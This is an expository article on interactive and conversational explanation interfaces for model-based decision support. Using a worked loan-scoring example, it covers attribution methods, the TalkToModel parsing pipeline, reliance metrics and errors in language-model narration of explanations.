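# Interactive and conversational explanation interfaces for decision support

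## What does it mean to question a model rather than read an explanation of it?

Interactive explanation interfaces let a person question a prediction model by asking why it gave a particular output, changing an input to see what happens, or objecting to one of the reasons. Most of them serve decision support, where a model gives advice and a person makes the decision, acting as a safeguard. For example, a doctor sees a risk score before choosing a treatment, or a judge sees one before setting bail. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) describes the ideal as following the advice if and only if it is correct, but notes that people often cannot tell correct advice from wrong.

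The usual explanation of a model's output is static. It appears once, in a fixed form, and the reader can't ask for more. Interactive interfaces let people ask the model questions. Whether that helps them catch the model's mistakes or mainly makes them more willing to follow it is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what people can ask and what researchers count as help.

### A loan model and its static explanations

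Take a model that advises a loan officer. It computes a score

z = −1 + 0.04 · income − 0.10 · debt − 0.8 · missed payments,

with income and debt in thousands, and the advice is to approve if z is 0 or more. An applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 8 and one missed payment. Her score is −1 + 2 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the advice is to refuse. Models in real use are seldom this simple, but here anyone can check an explanation by hand.

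A feature attribution gives each input a score for how far it pushed the prediction up or down from a point of comparison. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 55, a debt of 7 and half a missed payment, which makes z = 0.1. Multiplying each weight by the applicant's difference from that average gives −0.4 for missed payments, −0.2 for income and −0.1 for debt. These add up to −0.7, the difference between the average applicant's 0.1 and this applicant's −0.6. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, so it can also handle models whose inputs interact. For a plain weighted sum with independent inputs, it produces the numbers above.

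LIME works differently, as *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes. It explains the case with a simple model. To build that model, LIME generates many slightly altered versions of the case, records the original model's output for each, and fits the simple model to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original case. For the loan score, a plain version of LIME would return the weights themselves (0.04, −0.10 and −0.8). SHAP and LIME can therefore give different numbers for the same applicant without either being wrong.

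A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input varies. In this case, the plot for income is a straight line that rises by 0.04 per thousand and crosses zero at 52.5 thousand. That crossing point describes applicants in general, but this applicant has 0.5 more missed payments and slightly more debt than average, so she would need an income of 65 thousand to reach zero.

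That figure of 65 comes from a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Any one of three changes would have been enough: an income of 65, a debt of 2, or no missed payments.

A decision path is the series of tests that leads to a result in a decision tree. The loan model is not a tree, so someone would have to fit a tree that imitates it. A path such as "at least one missed payment, income under 65, refuse" gives the right result for this applicant. But it would also refuse a person with an income of 60, one missed payment and no debt, whom the loan model would comfortably approve with a score of 0.6.

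Each of these explanations is correct or nearly correct, but each can easily lead to a mistake. Suppose the applicant sees only the attributions. Missed payments lowered her score by 0.4 and she fell 0.6 short, so she may conclude that even a clean record would not have been enough. In fact, a clean record would add 0.8 and bring her score to 0.2, which is an approval. The −0.4 compares her with an average applicant, who has half a missed payment, but the screen doesn't show this. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) studies this kind of error. It examines whether people who look for information that an explanation lacks notice that it is missing or rely on unfounded assumptions. It also tests whether a dashboard or a conversation can correct the misunderstanding afterwards.

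### Forms of interactivity

The applicant, or the loan officer, could get past the misreading in several ways, and they call for quite different machinery.

The simplest way to question a model is to choose another explanation. An explanation dashboard lets users do this by opening several kinds of explanation on a point-and-click screen. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) presents a dashboard for loan approval, with separate tabs for partial dependence, SHAP, counterfactuals, decision paths and a what-if tool.

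They also built conversational explanation interfaces, which answer questions about a model in dialogue. In the menu version, users pick a category of question and then a query, such as what smallest change would flip the prediction. In the free-text version, they type any question, and a language model selects one of the same five methods and writes up its result. (TalkToModel, an earlier free-text system, also turns typed questions into computations.) The dashboard and the two dialogues used the same explanations, so dialogue added only a way to find them, an order to see them in, and some wording.

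In what-if exploration, users change the inputs themselves and see how the prediction changes. If the applicant sets missed payments to zero, she sees a score of 0.2, which immediately corrects her mistake. But she has to think of trying that change and may never do so, whereas in a counterfactual explanation an algorithm chooses the change for her.

People may also dispute a reason. The applicant might object that the bank lost her payment, in which case the officer can correct the input and rerun the model. Or she might accept the record but argue that a payment missed during a hospital stay is weak evidence of whether she will repay. She can't express that objection by changing an input, so an interface that handles it needs some way to represent reasons and what counts against them.

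Finally, a user may correct the model. Weld and Bansal retell a case in which a model of pneumonia deaths learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk, probably because asthma patients in the data had received faster and more aggressive treatment. The model was a sum of separate, visible terms, so a doctor could set the asthma term to zero. In the loan model, an officer who thought one missed payment counted for too much could cut its weight from 0.8 to 0.2. The applicant's score would rise to 0 and the advice would change to approval, as it would for many others with a missed payment. Corrections are hard to carry out when the explanation only approximates a complicated model, since, as Weld and Bansal concede, there is no general way to translate an edit of the approximation back into the original.

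### The case for dialogue

Questioning a program about its advice goes back to the 1970s with MYCIN, a system that chained if-then rules to advise physicians on infections. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, MYCIN's question facility began as a debugging aid. A command named RULE printed the LISP code for the rule under consideration. The team realised that physicians might find an English version useful, then replaced RULE with WHY and added another command, HOW.

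*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient's infection was acquired in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program lists what it has already established about the organism (its stain, shape and use of oxygen) and gives the rule that needs the missing fact: if the infection was not acquired in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to a certain family. Typing WHY again moves up one goal in the program's stored tree of goals and rules, and shows that the family matters for identifying the organism. HOW moves down the tree to show how the program established a fact. When asked about the organism's use of oxygen, the program cites a rule; when asked about the stain, it replies that the physician supplied that fact.

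Unlike most later explanations, these showed the rules the program had actually run. The MYCIN team was frank about their faults. The program didn't keep track of the conversation, so each question had to restate its subject. Simple questions could mean four or five things depending on what the user already knew. The program could also cite a rule without being able to explain why the rule held.

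*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. It finds that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that they expect one or two selected causes, hardly ever the complete set. The unstated alternative, which Miller calls the foil, determines which causes are relevant. If the applicant wants to know why she was refused when a neighbour with the same income and debt but a clean record was approved, the missed payment is the whole answer. Income and debt are irrelevant because they are the same for both. A static list of attributions compares her with the average applicant, whether or not that is the comparison she has in mind.

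Miller takes the social part of his account largely from the psychologist Denis Hilton, who separates finding the cause of an event from explaining it to somebody. Hilton treats explaining as a conversation, which follows the rules of cooperative talk that the philosopher Paul Grice described: say what you have evidence for, say as much as the other person needs and no more, keep to the point, and be clear. An experiment by Slugoski and colleagues supports this view. Participants read a police report about a boy, George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. Some believed that the partner already knew about George, others that the partner knew the circumstances of the fight. Participants picked causes that they thought would be new to the partner, which is impossible when everybody gets the same explanation.

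Weld and Bansal add a reason specific to machine learning. To be understandable to a person, an explanation of a very complex model must leave something out, and the reader cannot know whether the omission mattered. They propose letting users drill down "until they are satisfied with their understanding", and list seven follow-up actions: changing the foil, asking for more detail, asking what in the training data led to the decision, asking which small changes would alter the output, changing the vocabulary of the explanation, altering the input, and adjusting the model.

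Satisfaction is a weak rule for when to stop asking questions. The same paper cites a psychological finding by Koehler that merely presenting an explanation of a claim makes people think the claim more likely to be true, so a user may well feel satisfied too early. The evidence from human conversation shows how people explain and what they find relevant, but it does not measure whether the listener then makes better use of an adviser who is sometimes wrong. The MYCIN chapter lists persuasion among the purposes of explanation, alongside understanding, debugging, education and acceptance. A survey of 200 physicians by the same group addressed acceptance, finding that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program.

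These arguments support letting users ask follow-up questions in any form, which doesn't require a chatbot. Miller points out that a user can ask a question by manipulating a visual object and get the answer as a picture. Weld and Bansal give a sample dialogue in English but say that a graphical interface would probably be better.

### What people ask

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) offers the most concrete support for follow-up questions, a catalogue of them called a "question bank". Liao, Gruen and Miller worked out which user questions each explanation method then available could answer, and took the resulting bank to 20 designers and other practitioners working on AI products at IBM. The loan example yields a question for each of the bank's nine categories.

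| Category | A question about the loan model | An answer, or where to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Which past applicants did the developers train it on? | Documentation of the data |
| Output | What does a score of −0.6 mean? | Refusal; approval starts at 0 |
| Performance | How often is it wrong? | Test results |
| How | How does income count in general? | Each extra thousand adds 0.04 |
| Why | Why this score? | Missed payments −0.4, income −0.2, debt −0.1, against the average |
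| Why not | Why not an approval? | The score fell 0.6 short; a clean record would have covered it |
| What if | What if her income were 60? | Score −0.2, still a refusal |
| How to be that | What would get her approved? | Income 65, or debt 2, or no missed payments |
| How to still be this | How far could her income rise without changing the advice? | To anything below 65 |

No single method supplies every entry in the right-hand column. Attribution mainly answers the "why" row and counterfactuals the "how to be that" row, while the first three rows need facts about the data and testing that the formula doesn't contain. Of the 170 user questions from the interviews, 124 fitted the nine categories. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the other 46 as specific to one product and sorted the rest into five further forms. The interviewees were designers reporting what users ask, so the counts are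 second-hand and show the range of questions better than their frequency.

Researchers still use the question bank. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned it into a design procedure in which a team collects its users' questions before picking explanation methods. He and colleagues chose their five methods to cover six of the nine categories, leaving out input, output and performance. *SimXAI* (2026), a study of conversational explanation, takes its test questions from the same taxonomy.

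Lay people also ask questions that the nine categories barely cover. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) collected 40 conversations about explanations with participants from four groups of disciplines. Participants asked 87 questions about general concepts, such as what a deep learning model or an explanation method is. They also asked how the explanation on the screen had been produced, or asked for a different one to compare it with. An interface that offers only the nine categories is designed for users who don't need to ask such questions.

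### Following advice and telling right from wrong

All this makes it plausible that people want to question a model, but testing whether doing so improves their decisions requires a measure. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, while overreliance means following wrong advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) proposed the two ratios that many studies now use. Both require the person to decide alone first, then see the advice and decide again.

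Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) is the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative positive self-reliance (RSR) is the rate at which people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed at first. If the officer and the model both favour refusal from the start, we cannot tell from a final refusal whether the advice had any influence.

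Suppose a loan officer and the model disagree on ten applications, and repayment records later show that each was right about five. The officer reviews the ten without an explanation interface, and a comparable officer reviews them with one.

| | Without the interface | With the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (5 cases): officer switched | 2 | 4 |
| Model wrong (5 cases): officer held firm | 4 | 2 |
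| RAIR | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| RSR | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Advice followed, of 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Final decisions right, of 10 | 6 | 6 |

RAIR has doubled but RSR has halved, and the number of right decisions has not changed. A study that reported only RAIR could therefore claim a success. The officer follows more advice with the interface but is no better at discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Without the interface, the officer followed 40 per cent of the right advice and 20 per cent of the wrong advice. With it, the figures were 80 and 60 per cent, so the gap is 20 points both times. (In general the gap is RAIR + RSR − 1, which is zero for somebody who follows all advice, follows none, or tosses a coin.) If discrimination had improved, the officer might have switched in four of the five cases where the advice was right and refused to switch in four of the five where it was wrong, making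 eight right decisions.

Accuracy can hide the difference too. If the same rates applied to 100 disagreements in which the model is right 80 times, the officer without the interface would make 32 + 16 = 48 right decisions and the officer with it would make 64 + 8 = 72. This large gain comes entirely from deferring more often to a model that is usually right. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an intervention can improve decisions solely by making people follow more advice. If the model were right in only 20 of the 100 disagreements, the officer without the interface would make 72 right decisions and the officer with it would make 48.

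Real studies show both patterns. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with half the AI's advice wrong by design, so that always following it would do no better than guessing. Using LIME to highlight the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, while RSR fell from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People accepted right and wrong advice about equally often without the highlights (30 and 28 per cent), but accepted right advice somewhat more often than wrong with them (39 and 31 per cent). A static explanation therefore helped people discriminate somewhat between right and wrong advice, though the rise in RAIR was only just significant and final accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups.

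Other results are closer to those in the table. In the loan study by He and colleagues, average RAIR was 0.35 without explanations and 0.60 with the menu-driven conversational interface, while RSR fell from 0.57 to 0.23. Static explanations can have a similar effect. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that those containing examples came with higher RAIR than feature-based ones and lower RSR than no explanation, though both results had wide margins of error. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations improved appropriate reliance overall, by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Their effect on whether people followed advice did not differ between right and wrong advice, and the researchers caution against interpreting the gain as a better ability to tell the two apart.

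The two ratios are much more informative than a rate of agreement, but they have limits. They require a first unaided decision, and Schoeffer and colleagues object that many real decisions do not include one. People who have committed to an answer may also stick to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, counts RAIR and RSR as one of three main approaches and finds little research on whether they are valid across domains.

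### Engagement, understanding and decision quality

Studies of explanation interfaces report several kinds of outcome that are easy to confuse. Engagement is how absorbed people are in using the interface. He et al. measured it with a questionnaire, and other signs of it are the time people spend and the number of questions they ask. Decision quality is how often the final decision is right.

Understanding lies between them and is the hardest to measure. Researchers can ask people whether they feel they understand, or they can test them. He et al. did both, testing participants by comparing the features they named as most important with SHAP's ranking. A stricter test is the simulation task, in which people predict the model's output. Weld and Bansal prefer a variant in which people predict how the output will change when an input changes. An officer would pass this test by knowing, for example,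 that five thousand more in income would still leave the applicant short. Opening every tab and enjoying the interface may not be enough to pass.

An officer who passes the test may know exactly how much a missed payment counts against an applicant in the model and still have no idea whether this woman will repay. It helps to have information the model lacks, for instance that the bank lost the payment. Decisions can also improve without any understanding of the model. The officer whose total rose from 48 to 72 needed to learn only that the model was usually right.

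## How does a system turn a typed question into a computed explanation?

When a loan officer picks a question from a menu, the choice determines which explanation the software has to compute. If the officer instead types a question such as "would she get it on 60?", a program must first work out which applicant, which input and which computation the officer means. If the program gets this wrong, the officer will get the answer to a different question, even if the explanation method works correctly.

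*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that answers questions about any classifier trained on tabular data by translating each question into a short program. Several later systems extend or compete with TalkToModel.

### From a sentence to a program

The programs combine about two dozen operations. Filter selects rows of the table, change alters an input, and predict runs the model. Others rank the most important inputs, search for counterfactuals, measure accuracy or summarise the model's typical mistakes. Suppose the applicant is number 7 in the table and the officer types "What would the model predict for applicant 7 if her income were 60?" The matching program, called a parse, is

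`predict(change(filter(data, id, 7, =), income, 60, set))`

It runs from the inside out. Filter finds applicant 7, change sets her income to 60, and predict computes the new score, −0.2.

This notation makes the structure visible, but TalkToModel's parses look more like English. It translates "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" into "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3". Slack and colleagues dropped brackets and commas wherever they could, because language models translate more accurately into text that resembles ordinary language.

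Setting up TalkToModel for a new dataset starts with a grammar, a set of rules that define which parses are allowed. The rules for combining operations are the same for every dataset, but the input names come from the dataset's table. For the loan model, the only inputs that can follow "change" are income, debt and missed payments. Numbers can't be listed in advance, so the system takes them from the question, including numbers written as words.

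Next, the system needs examples to learn from. Collecting thousands of real questions for every new model is impractical, so Slack and colleagues wrote 687 templates with gaps in them. One reads "Explain the predictions on data with [numeric feature] greater than [value]", and has a parse with the same gaps. TalkToModel fills the gaps from the table. With three numeric inputs and two sample values for each, that template yields six pairs of question and parse. The full set usually has 20,000 to 40,000 pairs, after some thinning to keep templates with many gaps from dominating.

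TalkToModel then uses these pairs to fine-tune T5, a language model that turns one text into another. Without constraints, T5 might write a parse that the system can't run, such as one that changes "salary" in a table that only has "income". TalkToModel prevents this with guided decoding. T5 writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing by probability. At each step, the system sets the probability of every token the grammar forbids to zero, so the output is always a valid program.

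The program may still be the wrong one, because the officer's question contains two numbers, 7 and 60, and the grammar would also accept an income of 7.

After parsing a question, TalkToModel runs the parse and inserts the results into a prewritten reply that also restates what it computed ("On data with age greater than 30.0, the model predicts..."). Slack and colleagues chose fixed wording so that the reply could not contain anything invented.

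Now the officer types "what if it were 65?" This sentence names neither the applicant nor the input, and T5 reads only the current sentence. TalkToModel deals with context through two further operations. Previous filter looks back through the conversation for the last selection of rows, and previous operation looks back for the last thing done with them. The parse the officer needs is

`predict(change(prev_filter(conversation), income, 65, set))`

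which gives a score of exactly 0, an approval. If the last filter was itself a previous filter, the system follows the chain back to the original selection, so the officer can go on asking about "her" for as long as she likes. But previous filter only recovers the applicant. "Income" has to come from somewhere too, and nothing in "what if it were 65?" favours income over debt.

### Choosing which explanation to compute

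The question "Why was she refused?" doesn't specify which explanation method to use. SHAP and LIME can give different explanations for the same applicant, and few users have a preference between methods. Unless the user names one, TalkToModel computes several explanations and keeps the one that scores best on a test of faithfulness to the model.

The idea behind the test is that if an explanation has found the inputs that matter most, disturbing those inputs should move the prediction a lot. Slack and colleagues call the size of the movement the fudge score:

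Fudge(f, x, m) = (1/N) · Σₙ |f(x) − f(x + εₙ ⊙ m)|

Here x is the case and f(x) is the model's predicted probability for it. The mask m has a 1 for each input to disturb and a 0 for each input to leave alone. Each εₙ is a fresh draw of random noise, and ⊙ multiplies noise and mask entry by entry, so that only the marked inputs change. The score is the average change in the prediction over N = 10,000 draws. TalkToModel computes it for the explanation's top-ranked input, then for its top two, and so on up to half the inputs, and adds up the results:

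Faith = Fudge(top 1) + Fudge(top 2) + … + Fudge(top K)

The candidates are a version of SHAP and four versions of LIME, which differ in how much more weight they give to altered cases close to the original. The system chooses the candidate with the largest total. If totals are within 0.01 of each other, it chooses the explanation whose ranking changes least when the case changes slightly.

The loan model has three inputs, so K is 1 and only the top-ranked input counts. If we use the score in place of a probability, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 (about 0.04 in average size), an explanation that puts missed payments first gets 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032. This easily beats one that puts income first, which gets 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.

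But the noise is the same size for every input, so the result depends on the units. If the bank recorded income in hundreds of thousands, the weight on income would be 4 and the explanation that ranked it first would get the highest score, 0.16, even though the model's decisions would be the same. Anyone using this test needs to put the inputs on a common scale first. The test also scores only the ranking. An explanation that listed the missed payment as helping the applicant would score as well as one that listed it as hurting her, as long as both ranked it first.

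Slack and colleagues checked the procedure with two measures from a separate toolkit. The first measures how much predictions move when the top-ranked half of the inputs is disturbed. The selected explanations scored 0.107 on diabetes data, against 0.083 for SHAP, the best single method, and also came first on the other two datasets. This result is nearly guaranteed, because the procedure picks whichever explanation does best on almost the same quantity. The second measure is a fairer check. It disturbs the bottom-ranked half, which should move predictions little if the explanation is good. The selected explanations did best on two datasets and about as well as the best version of LIME on the third.

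### How often the parse is right

To test the translation step, Slack and colleagues wrote 50 questions with correct parses for each of three datasets, covering credit risk in Germany, reoffending (the COMPAS data) and diabetes. Crowd workers reworded every question eight times. Removing poor rewordings left 146 to 201 questions per dataset. A parse counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly.

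The table shows the percentage of exact matches. A question is "seen" if the combination of operations it needs also occurs in the training pairs, and "unseen" otherwise. The nearest-neighbour method reuses the parse of the most similar training question. GPT-J, a larger language model, was prompted with five or ten examples and not fine-tuned, and the table shows its better result.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbour | GPT-J | T5 Large, all | T5 Large, seen | T5 Large, unseen |
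|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 16.5 | 40.0 | 63.5 | 74.6 | 44.6 |
| COMPAS | 21.9 | 42.5 | 66.4 | 76.9 | 24.1 |
| Diabetes | 8.4 | 44.7 | 76.8 | 84.4 | 51.2 |

Newer models do better, though these older figures still show where the difficulty lies. Fine-tuning T5 on generated pairs worked better than prompting a much larger model, but T5 generalized poorly to new combinations. On the COMPAS data, it got 7 of the 29 unseen questions right. The system would have been fairly dependable for standard questions, but it would have misread about half or more of those that combined two requests in a sentence.

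Slack and colleagues also report that the grammar covers 30 of the 31 core questions in Liao and colleagues' question bank. This means that a person can write a suitable parse by hand, which is a much weaker claim than that T5 finds it. Some of the parses also answer the question only loosely. When asked how far an applicant could change and still get the same prediction, the system generates 100 counterfactuals, which are cases where the prediction flips, and reports the smallest changes among them. This is an estimate, because a smaller change outside the sample could also flip the prediction.

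### Menus, classifiers and query languages

The simplest way to avoid misreading typed questions is to have users choose from a list instead. In He and colleagues' menu interface, each of the five queries leads to one fixed method. Only two need anything more from the user, who selects a feature from a drop-down list for one and enters new input values for the other. The software can't mistake debt for income, but users have to find their question on the list or settle for a similar one.

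An intent classifier accepts free text but still chooses from a fixed list. XAgent, a chatbot that Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert published in 2023, works this way. It turns the user's sentence into numbers that represent its meaning and looks for the closest match in a bank of phrases the researchers collected. According to *SimXAI*, when no match is good enough, the chatbot replies that it may not have understood and suggests questions the user might have meant.

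Matching whole sentences works poorly when questions contain details. "What if her income were 60?" and "what if her debt were 60?" are nearly the same sentence, but they need different computations. *InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which adapts TalkToModel to text classifiers, therefore splits the task in two. One small classifier picks the operation, and another labels the words that fill its slots, such as an ID, a number or a class name. On questions that participants typed in the user study, this method parsed 79 to 84 per cent exactly right, depending on the dataset, compared with 30 to 34 per cent for similarity matching. InterroLang also stores the IDs mentioned earlier, so it can tell which sample a user means by "this sample".

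Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2024) built *CoXQL*, a benchmark for translating questions into the query language. It has 31 operations and 1,179 pairs of questions and parses, plus a separate test set. For instance, "How would you flip the prediction for id 23?" should become "filter id 23 and cfe", where cfe stands for counterfactual explanation. They compared seven language models under several prompting strategies. The largest model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, did best, with 93.8 per cent exact matches. It first chose an operation, then was given examples of that operation and filled in the details, and a program checked the result against a template. Matching by similarity reached 44 per cent on the same questions.

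Even so, every model failed on "Top 3 important features for id 3!", whichever strategy it used. Some parses had the right instance and number of features but specified LIME, when the user hadn't asked for a particular method. Others specified all the features instead of three. An exact-match score counts both as wrong, although the first error would hardly trouble a user. It also gives no extra weight to more serious errors, such as explaining the wrong applicant.

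*LLMCheckup* (2024) lets users question a language model about its own behaviour, and the same model parses their questions. This avoids running a second model, but users must then rely on the model to interpret their questions correctly, even though they are examining it because they aren't sure how well it works.

Systems that perform well in English can do much worse in other languages. Wang, Anikina and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Datasets for Custom Input Extraction and Explanation Requests Parsing*, translated the benchmark into four more languages. A 72-billion-parameter model that scored 94.7 per cent in English with the template-checking strategy scored 57.5 in Chinese, 48.7 in German and 42.5 in Telugu. Adding a grammar, much as TalkToModel does, raised these scores to 88.5, 77.9 and 77.9, but lowered the English score to 88.5.

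### Agents that call explanation tools

Current systems mostly drop the special query language. They give a general language model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes, and let the model call them. In the loop that *Show Me How* (2025) describes, the language model selects an action and its inputs, software carries out the action, and the result goes back to the model, which either takes another step or replies to the user.

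*SimXAI* measures how well this works. Its eleven functions come from the question bank. The language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 trained to call tools, first determines whether the question needs a tool. If so, it picks a function and looks for the arguments in the question and then in the earlier conversation. If an argument is still missing, it prompts the user for it. A new dataset requires no templates or fine-tuning. Because the model's input includes the whole conversation, it can use the preceding sentence about income to interpret "what if it were 65?"

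The model picked the right function for 86 per cent of 462 single questions, 88 per cent of questions in short exchanges, and 92.5 and 96 per cent in longer dialogues. The last three figures rest on 26, 40 and 31 questions, and another language model wrote the longer dialogues, so the apparent improvement with context may not mean much. The 86 per cent is lower than the best result on *CoXQL*, even though this test is easier. It scores only the choice of function, so a call to the what-if function with the wrong input or the wrong applicant would count as correct. But the model is far smaller than the one behind the *CoXQL* record and small by the standards of 2026. The researchers tried no other model, so these results are a poor guide to how the strongest current models would perform.

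There is less evidence on arguments. The closest measurement comes from the multilingual study, which also tested whether models can extract a text that the user has typed into a question, such as a film review to classify. In English, the best model scored 93.6 per cent on identifying the type of request and 89.1 on extracting the text. If the two kinds of error were independent, it would get both right roughly 83 per cent of the time. Some of the failed extractions contained words the user had never typed, and others were cut short. In Telugu, the same model scored 36.4 on extraction, less than half the score of a small fine-tuned model. These tests used single requests outside a running agent. Users of an agent that explains predictions would care about the share of calls in which the function and all its arguments are right, but this work does not measure it.

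Tool calling also brings a kind of failure that a query language rules out. When the SimXAI model decides that a question needs no tool, it answers from what it learned in training. That is fine for "what is a counterfactual?" For "does income matter much to this model?" it would produce a believable answer with no computation behind it. (The agent may also misreport a result that it computed correctly, which is a separate problem.)

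### When a misreading looks like an answer

*SimXAI* gives an example of TalkToModel misinterpreting a follow-up question. A user asks about a patient's diabetes risk, "What if the glucose was 50?", and the system replies that diabetes is still unlikely. The user then asks, "What if it was 105?", and the system replies that diabetes is likely with glucose set to 50 and BMI set to 105. It seems that the system kept the earlier change and applied 105 to BMI because the second question didn't name an input. With the SimXAI layer added, the system correctly answers in the same conversation that diabetes remains unlikely at a glucose level of 105.

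The loan officer's follow-up could go wrong in the same way. If the system parsed "what if it were 65?" as a debt of 65 and an income of 60, the score would be −1 + 2.4 − 6.5 − 0.8 = −5.9, a clear refusal, when the correct answer is an approval. An officer who didn't notice the error would conclude that even a much higher income couldn't get the application approved.

A misread question does more damage than an error message. After an error message, the user knows that nothing has been computed, and she rephrases the question or gives up. A misread question produces a grammatical reply with real numbers, and the reply is true, since the model would refuse an applicant with that debt. The user can't spot the mistake from what she already knows, because she asked in order to find out. Guided decoding makes such mistakes more likely because it ensures that every parse will run, which turns some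 failures that would have stopped the system into valid programs for the wrong question.

A user study in *SimXAI* suggests that people do miss such errors. Thirty lay participants used both the original TalkToModel and a version with a new conversational layer to answer questions about a diabetes model. The data, model and explanation methods were the same in both versions. Of the questions they answered, participants got 59.0 per cent right with the original and 92.1 per cent with the new version. They gave 100 wrong answers with the original and 19 with the new version, but declared a question impossible to answer 24 times with each. If the system's misreadings were easy to notice, participants should have done this more often with the original. Some of the extra mistakes may not be parsing errors, because the new layer also words the replies, and people can misread a correct reply.

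This also casts doubt on an earlier, more favorable figure. In their own user study, Slack and colleagues counted only 6 messages out of more than 1,000 that the conversational side of TalkToModel failed to resolve. Their participants had different questions to answer, which may explain part of the gap, but a count of unresolved messages can easily leave out those the system resolved wrongly.

Designers have several safeguards, most of which work only if the system detects a problem. InterroLang asks a clarifying question when several operations score about equally well or when a required slot is empty ("Could you please specify for which instance I should provide a counterfactual?"). SimXAI asks when it can't find an argument. Neither check would catch a confident mistake like the one in the BMI case, where every slot had a value and the program was valid.

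Echoing the parse doesn't require the system to detect a possible misreading. The reply lists the rows, inputs and values the computation used, and the user can compare them with what she meant. TalkToModel's fixed replies already do this, and the reply about BMI did name BMI. Anyone who read that whole sentence would notice that a BMI of 105 is absurd, but a debt of 65 thousand wouldn't stand out. The echo would probably work better as a separate line above the answer, with the applicant, the input and the value in fields that the officer could correct. Neither Slack and colleagues nor *SimXAI* measured how often people catch a misreading from the wording of a reply.

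Another option is to show the computation. *ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of the same name that combines ready-made tools with others it generates during the conversation. The system proposes a plan for answering the question and keeps the user involved in the process. A plan is easier to check than a finished answer because the user can see the steps before being swayed by the result. However, users also have to do more, since they must follow the steps well enough to notice if one is wrong.

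*SimXAI* objects to how ECHO uses this human check. It quotes Vanbrabant and colleagues as accepting that an answer may be unhelpful or incorrect, and suggesting that the language model can try again until the answer is satisfactory. But if the officer already expects a refusal, the reply about a debt of 65 will seem plausible, and she'll have no reason to ask for another.

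## Can a language model faithfully put another method's explanation into words?

After the software runs the right computation, it still has to put the result into words. TalkToModel inserts the numbers into fixed sentences. Most newer systems, including the free-text interface of He and colleagues, pass the numbers to a language model, which writes the reply. Using a language model to retell the output of another explanation method is called narration. The officer then depends on both the explanation method and the language model to learn what the loan model did, and either can be wrong.

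### From numbers to a narrative

The pipeline starts with a method such as SHAP, which computes the attributions. Software puts them into a prompt, and the language model turns the prompt into a short text. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, use a simple prompt. It has a general instruction, a line about what the model predicts, a list of inputs with their values and contributions, and a note on how to read the list. For the loan applicant, the list would be

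`(missed payments, 1, −0.4), (income, 50, −0.2), (debt, 8, −0.1)`

A faithful narrative might read: "The model advises refusal. Compared with the average applicant, her missed payment lowered her score most, by 0.4. Her income of 50 thousand lowered it by 0.2 and her debt of 8 thousand by 0.1."

The list has no information about the average applicant, so a narrative based only on the list would probably leave out the comparison. Other prompts include averages. For example, *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) gives the language model the average of each input over the training data and only the four largest attributions.

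Many prompts also ask for more than a restatement. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model being explained could have made its prediction. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues told their language models to suggest why each input could have had its effect. Those suggestions come from the language model's general knowledge, since an attribution contains no reasons.

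### Kinds of error

| Error | A sentence from a faulty narrative | The facts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign | "Her income of 50 thousand counted in her favour." | Income lowered the score by 0.2 |
| Wrong order | "The main obstacle was her income." | The missed payment lowered it twice as much |
| Wrong value | "She has missed two payments." | She has missed one |
| Omission | "Her missed payment and her income explain the refusal." | Debt lowered the score too, by 0.1 |
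| Invented reason | "A missed payment shows that she struggles to plan ahead." | The model multiplies a count by a weight and has no data on planning |
| Unsupported advice | "If she brings her debt down to the average, she should be approved." | With a debt of 7, the score is −0.5, still a refusal |

Only a counterfactual explanation or another run of the model can show which change would be enough, but the last error is easy to make because the narrative has just listed debt as a problem.

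Published narratives contain such mistakes. In a sample loan story from Martens and colleagues, the applicant lives in his own house, but the table above the story lists his housing as rented. They used the first output rather than choosing a good one, so the story is a fair sample of what GPT-4 produced at the time.

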